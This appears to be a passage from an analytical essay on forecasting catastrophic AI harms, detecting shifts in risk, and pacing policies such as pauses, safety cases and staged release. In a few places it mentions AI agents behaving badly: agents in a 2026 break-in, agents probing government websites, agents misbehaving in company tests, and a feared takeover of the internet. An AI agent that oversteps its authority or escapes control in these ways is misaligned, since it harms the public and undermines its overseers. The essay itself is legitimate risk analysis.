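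Retesting is most useful when researchers discover a danger late. Suppose they find in 2028 that new models can disable a type of industrial control system. They could run the same test on stored models from 2025, 2026 and 2027 to see which was the first that could do it. That would date the change more precisely than the incident record, and help the analyst decide which past accidents belong to the same regime as the new ones. A common test would also supply the capability scores for the line that joins regimes.

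But a stored model does not preserve the conditions in which people used it. In 2025, that model had millions of users, some of whom were trying to misuse it. It ran with particular filters and tools, and companies had not yet fixed flaws that they have since fixed. An old model may fail to break into a modern network because defenders have improved, even if it could have broken into the networks of its time. Researchers could rebuild a few old networks for a test, but they could not recreate the habits of the people who ran them or the plans of those who wanted to attack them.

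Retesting an old model can also overstate the danger it posed at the time. By 2028, researchers will know better ways to get past a model's safeguards and to help it with long tasks, so a retest may reveal abilities that nobody could use in 2025.

Retesting an old model can improve estimates of how often it fails or what it can do, but not of how often its failures would have become disasters. Estimating that still requires records of how people used the model, what they connected it to and what happened when it failed.

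### When detection comes late

A forecaster who discovers that a past regime was dangerous should change the forecast for the next one, even though it is too late to prevent the past regime's accidents. Suppose the ten regimes from before have an average index of 1 and a spread of 0.3 in the log index, and good late data have shown their indices almost exactly. Before the eleventh regime, the forecaster would put the chance of an index of 0.5 or lower at about one in 70. If the eleventh regime later turns out to have had an index of 0.5, the forecaster has to lower the average slightly and raise the spread to 0.35. The chance that the twelfth regime has an index of 0.5 or lower then rises to about one in 23.

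The single late discovery roughly triples the estimated chance of another very heavy tail, mainly because it shows that regimes can differ more than the forecaster had believed. A false alarm about a past regime would therefore also do harm, because forecasters would overestimate the danger of every later regime until somebody corrected the error.

Late detection can also help forecasters learn which warning signs are reliable. If investigators establish that the tail became heavier in 2026, they can check which tests, incident counts and expert forecasts from that year pointed to a change. A single success is weak evidence, because some of the dozens of indicators will have moved at the right time by chance. But over several regimes, forecasters could learn to rely on the indicators that repeatedly moved before severity did.

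A discovery about an old regime may matter most directly if something from that regime is still in use. Reactors built before Three Mile Island were still running when researchers reported in 2015 that the tail of nuclear accidents had become heavier. Open-weight AI models and code written by retired models can also stay in use. If investigators learn in 2028 that a model retired in 2026 often left a particular flaw in banking software, banks can still search for that flaw and fix it before criminals find it.

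## How should people forecast and decide when detection may come too late?

To allow for an undetected change, people can weight each plausible tail and average the forecasts. They can also act on weaker evidence if a false alarm does much less harm than a missed change. Slowing AI development could help too, but mainly by giving people time to test models and prepare defences. The training pauses of 2026 were far too short to add anything to the record of large harms.

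### Averaging over undetected changes

Suppose an analyst has to forecast how severe large-harm events will be over the next five years, and the old tail index was 1. The analyst thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the index stays at 1, a 15 percent chance that it has already fallen to 0.7 unnoticed, and a 5 percent chance that it will fall from 1 to 0.5 halfway through the period. In the last case, about half of the events come from the tail with index 1 and half from the tail with index 0.5.

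These weights are invented, but the method works with any others. The analyst works out the chance that an event exceeds a given size in each case, multiplies it by the weight and adds the results. For events with more than 500,000 deaths, this gives

0.80 × 0.0001 + 0.15 × 0.0016 + 0.05 × 0.0051 ≈ 0.0006

or about six times the chance under the old tail.

| A large event kills more than | If the index stays at 1 | Averaged forecast | Share of the forecast from the 5 percent case |
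|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 people | 1 in 100 | 1 in 60 | 16% |
| 500,000 people | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,750 | 44% |
| 50 million people | 1 in a million | 1 in 28,000 | 71% |

The case the analyst considers least likely, with 5 percent of the weight, contributes most of the risk of the largest disasters, while the old tail, with 80 percent of the weight, contributes only 2 percent. Leaving out the 5 percent case as too speculative would make the forecast for the bottom row more than three times too low. Averaging the tail indices instead of the probabilities would give an index of about 0.94 and a chance of 1 in 450,000, which is sixteen times too low.

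The forecast is therefore very sensitive to a weight that nobody can measure well. One way to choose it is to start from how often regimes change. If regimes last L years on average and a share q of changes halve the index, the chance of at least one halving in T years is

1 − e^(−qT/L)

With q = 0.1 and T = 5, this is 5 percent if regimes last ten years and 22 percent if they last two. We could estimate q by partially pooling data from past regimes, if enough of them had usable records.

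New evidence changes the weights slowly. If the analyst learns only that the next three large events each killed fewer than 5,000 people, the 15 percent chance of an unnoticed fall to 0.7 drops to 14 percent. It also helps to keep separate weights for different kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks and hospital errors, which are unlikely to change at the same time. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for assessing the machine-learning parts of self-driving cars, similarly estimates a separate failure probability for each driving situation.

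Expert judgment can partly make up for missing measurements. According to Anadolu Agency's *AI firms prepare for backlash over potential catastrophic event*, industry insiders said in October 2026 that a major AI-driven cyberattack could come within six to twelve months. But ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) reports that some critics dismissed the industry's earlier warnings as attempts to build excitement about its products. A forecaster can give a scenario more weight in response to such warnings without taking them at face value.

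### Acting on weaker evidence

An analyst can detect changes sooner by tolerating more false alarms. Under the formula for the cumulative-sum test, allowing a false alarm every 5 events instead of every 100 shortens the detection delay from 64 events to 22 if the index falls to 0.7, and from 15 to 5 if it falls to 0.5.

The new figures can't be right, though. A test that raises a false alarm every five events on average will not take 22 events to raise an alarm after the tail has become heavier. The formula is accurate only when false alarms are very rare. A simpler rule, raising an alarm whenever one event kills more than 250 people, gives a better idea of what is possible. It also produces a false alarm every five events on average, but its average delay is only 3.1 events after a fall to 0.7 and 2.2 after a fall to 0.5.

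A quick alarm is weak evidence. The table compares this rule with the earlier one, which waits for an event with more than 5,000 deaths. The comparison assumes a regime with three large events and an analyst who starts with a 10 percent belief that the index has halved.

| Alarm threshold | Chance of an alarm if nothing changed | Chance if the index halved | Belief after an alarm | Belief after no alarm |
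|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 deaths | 3% | 27% | 50% | 8% |
| 250 deaths | 49% | 83% | 16% | 4% |

The lower threshold catches three times as many real changes as the higher one, but an alarm raises the analyst's estimated probability of a real change only from 10 to 16 percent. Acting on that alarm makes sense if the response would prevent harm worth more than about six times its cost when the change is real. After an alarm at the higher threshold, preventing harm worth twice the cost is enough.

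People disagree about how much harm a false alarm would do. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, argues that too much regulation would do far less harm than too little, and that a society that stopped AI development needlessly would probably resume it before long. But delay also harms people. In an essay on slowing AI, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Repeated false alarms can also teach people to ignore real ones.

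The sensible response to a weak alarm is therefore usually a minor one, such as extra tests or a short delay. Inside OpenAI, when the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and they are expected to pause the activity if they cannot. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers. Stopping one training run for an afternoon causes so little disruption that many false alarms are acceptable, but that may not be true of shutting down a hospital's AI system.

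### Faster reports, slower turnover and staged release

Faster reporting gives an analyst more time without slowing anyone's research. Abraham and colleagues found that reports of autonomous-vehicle incidents arrived 170 days late on average. With that delay, most reports from a six-month regime would arrive after it had ended. Cutting the delay to two weeks would give the analyst five more months of usable evidence.

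Longer regimes barely help with large harms at their present rate. At one event every two years, doubling the average regime lifetime from two years to four raises the chance of collecting 15 events from 1 in 33,000 to 1 in 440. Longer regimes can matter more for smaller incidents. If there are 80 incidents a year and the rate doubles, detecting the change takes about eight weeks, so an extra month or two can determine whether the alarm comes in time.

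In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes a waiting period that would create such a gap. For 60 to 90 days, developers could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Other people could use the model in the meantime, so incident reports would still come in. If the incident rate doubled from 80 a year, this period would yield 5.1 to 7.6 nats of evidence, more than the usual alarm level of 4.6. The 14-day period that Anthropic has promised to try would yield only 1.2. Neither period would help if reports took 170 days to arrive.

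Staged deployment limits how many people a system can harm while its dangers are still unknown. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini developed a mathematical version of this idea, which they call "bootstrapping confidence", for self-driving cars. As Salako and Muhammad describe it, each stage depends on a cautious lower bound for the chance that the system will run without failure over the next limited period. Safe operation raises the bound, which can justify wider use.

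For example, suppose an assessor is 90 percent confident that a system has no dangerous fault, but has no idea how often it would fail if it had one. Before anyone uses it, the chance that the first stage is safe could be as low as 90 percent. Now suppose the system completes N uses safely. If a faulty system gets through each use safely with probability q, and uses are independent, the chance that the next M uses are also safe is

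(0.9 + 0.1 × q^(N+M)) / (0.9 + 0.1 × q^N)

The assessor doesn't know q, so the cautious choice is to assume the value that makes this chance lowest. Even then, the chance is 99.6 percent if the next stage is a tenth as large as all past use, 97.4 percent if it is equally large, and 92.7 percent if it is ten times as large. An operator who doubles total use at each stage therefore takes at most a 2.6 percent risk in each stage after the first.

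Over many stages, the total risk can still approach the original 10 percent doubt. The advantage is that a system with a frequent fault will probably fail while few people depend on it. But the calculation applies only as long as the system and its uses stay the same. If a new model arrives every few months, the operator has to start again each time or argue that the old model's record still counts.

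Small stages also produce less evidence. With a tenth of the users, 80 incidents a year become eight, and detecting a doubling takes about 18 months instead of eight weeks. Some dangers don't grow gradually with use. A single copy of a very capable model could cause a catastrophe, and a developer cannot limit the use of an open-weight model after releasing it. The Hugging Face break-in happened before any stage of public release that a regulator could have limited.

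### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026. In August, the company disclosed a two-week halt in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Its two main reasons were the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have "Critical" cyberattack abilities. OpenAI used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer while it looked to smaller runs for evidence that the models would behave as intended.

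Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused development work over safety. Its rules had committed it to pausing if a model reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic had once made a similar promise but dropped it in February 2026.

The second pause began in late September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* quotes the company as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again. OpenAI had resumed training by 24 October, about four weeks later, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after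 security overhaul* (2026).

Executives' views changed quickly too. In mid-August, Anthropic was still insisting that its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published less than a month later, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a group of agents as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face break-in, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group could take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

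Elon Musk agreed with Amodei, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to let in outside evaluators, which was one of the essay's proposals. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who believed that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies had a shared set of safety standards.

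Both pauses were too short to matter for accident statistics. If large-harm events happen once every two years, the expected number is 0.02 in two weeks and 0.04 in four. Even if the rate of smaller incidents had doubled from 80 a year, the two-week pause would have added only about 1.2 nats of evidence and the four-week pause about 2.4, too little to raise an alarm without earlier data.

A pause can also delay the next generation by much less than its own length. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that delaying one large training run by six weeks while other research continues would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although he thinks this is a slight underestimate. In the same model, applying a 60-to-90-day waiting period to every improvement from January 2027 would postpone the full automation of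 AI research by about two months. The model's uncertainty is wide, but these results show why the length of a pause is a poor measure of how much longer a regime will last.

Larger restrictions would allow more time. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the share of computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. They estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period of runaway AI progress, by about a year. At the present rate, that year would add an average of half a large-harm event to the record.

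Short pauses can still be useful for other kinds of evidence. METR can test a model in as little as a week or two, and an engineer can fix a known security flaw in less. OpenAI gave reasons of this kind for pausing, so the lack of accident data is not an argument against them.

### Three policies

When detection is slow, governments could demand convincing safety arguments before deployment, prepare society to withstand failures and learn from them, or slow development until there is better evidence.

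A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, describes a system in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model will not cause harm or escape human control. A company that fails must stop development until it has dealt with the auditors' concerns. The great advantage is that nobody has to wait for accidents. Because the company must stop if it cannot show that its model is safe, it also has a reason to choose designs that are easier to check. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers a well-run version ideal for this reason, but warns that judgments of risk are subjective and that a malicious or incompetent government could misuse them.

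Westover's main objection is that nobody knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Under commercial pressure, auditors might then approve dangerous models on weak arguments. According to *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, even after some very optimistic assumptions, a company would still need evidence 13 times as likely if its model is safe as if it is not, to bring existential risk down to 0.25 percent. By comparison, the absence of an alarm at the 5,000-death threshold after three large events is only 1.3 times as likely if the tail index is unchanged as if it has halved.

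Westover also argues that a check before deployment comes too late, because thieves can steal a model and agents can misbehave in the company's own tests. Amodei's proposed legislation would partly address this by requiring a risk assessment whenever a company begins training a new frontier model or using it internally. It would not settle how to judge whether the assessment is right.

Resilience, by contrast, can work even if nobody knows how dangerous a model is. A hospital that can treat patients for a week without its computers is safer whichever model attacks it. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, favour this approach. Real use also gives researchers something worth studying. Amodei makes a similar point about calls for a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of capable agents.

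The weakness of this policy is that people have to survive the first failures and learn from them in time. With a tail index of 0.5, one large event in a hundred kills more than 500,000 people, and that event could come first. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, but doubts that careful operation will be enough for much more powerful ones. Supporters can answer that better defences make the tail lighter. That is true of many cyberattacks, but only if defenders install the protection before attackers use the new model.

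The people who most want to slow development believe that neither auditors nor defenders are ready. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, because researchers are not close to knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China. The strongest argument for delay is that people can resume a project later but cannot undo a sufficiently large catastrophe.

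Amodei rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement* adds that slower progress could mean waiting longer for new cures. Other critics fear that computing power would pile up during a pause and cause a sudden jump when it ended. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, prefers to adjust the speed of development to how secure and resilient society is, but notes that nobody has agreed how. A slowdown also needs a clear condition for ending. Waiting for a record of 15 large-harm events would take about 30 years at the present rate, so supporters need to name a test or a research result instead.

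### The facts in dispute

People who share the same values could still choose different policies because they disagree about the facts. Safety cases are worth requiring if reviewers can tell a safe model from a dangerous one. Researchers could test this by giving reviewers models with hidden faults and counting how many they find. If reviewers miss most of them, their approval is weak evidence that a model is safe.

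Resilience depends on whether smaller failures with the same causes come before dangerous ones. People in the industry disagree about this. Some at OpenAI see the Hugging Face break-in as a one-off and expect better controls to prevent another, according to Mills, while other executives and researchers doubt that companies can prevent all such behaviour. Comparing the causes of small and large incidents would help, but there have been too few large ones so far.

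The value of a slowdown depends mainly on how quickly extra time makes AI safer. Amodei believes one or two years could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thinks it would take many more. They also disagree about whether rivals would use that time to catch up. Westover puts the American lead over China at several months, but argues that much Chinese progress builds on American work, so an American slowdown would slow China too. If Westover is wrong, an American pause longer than the lead could simply change which country's models begin the next regime.
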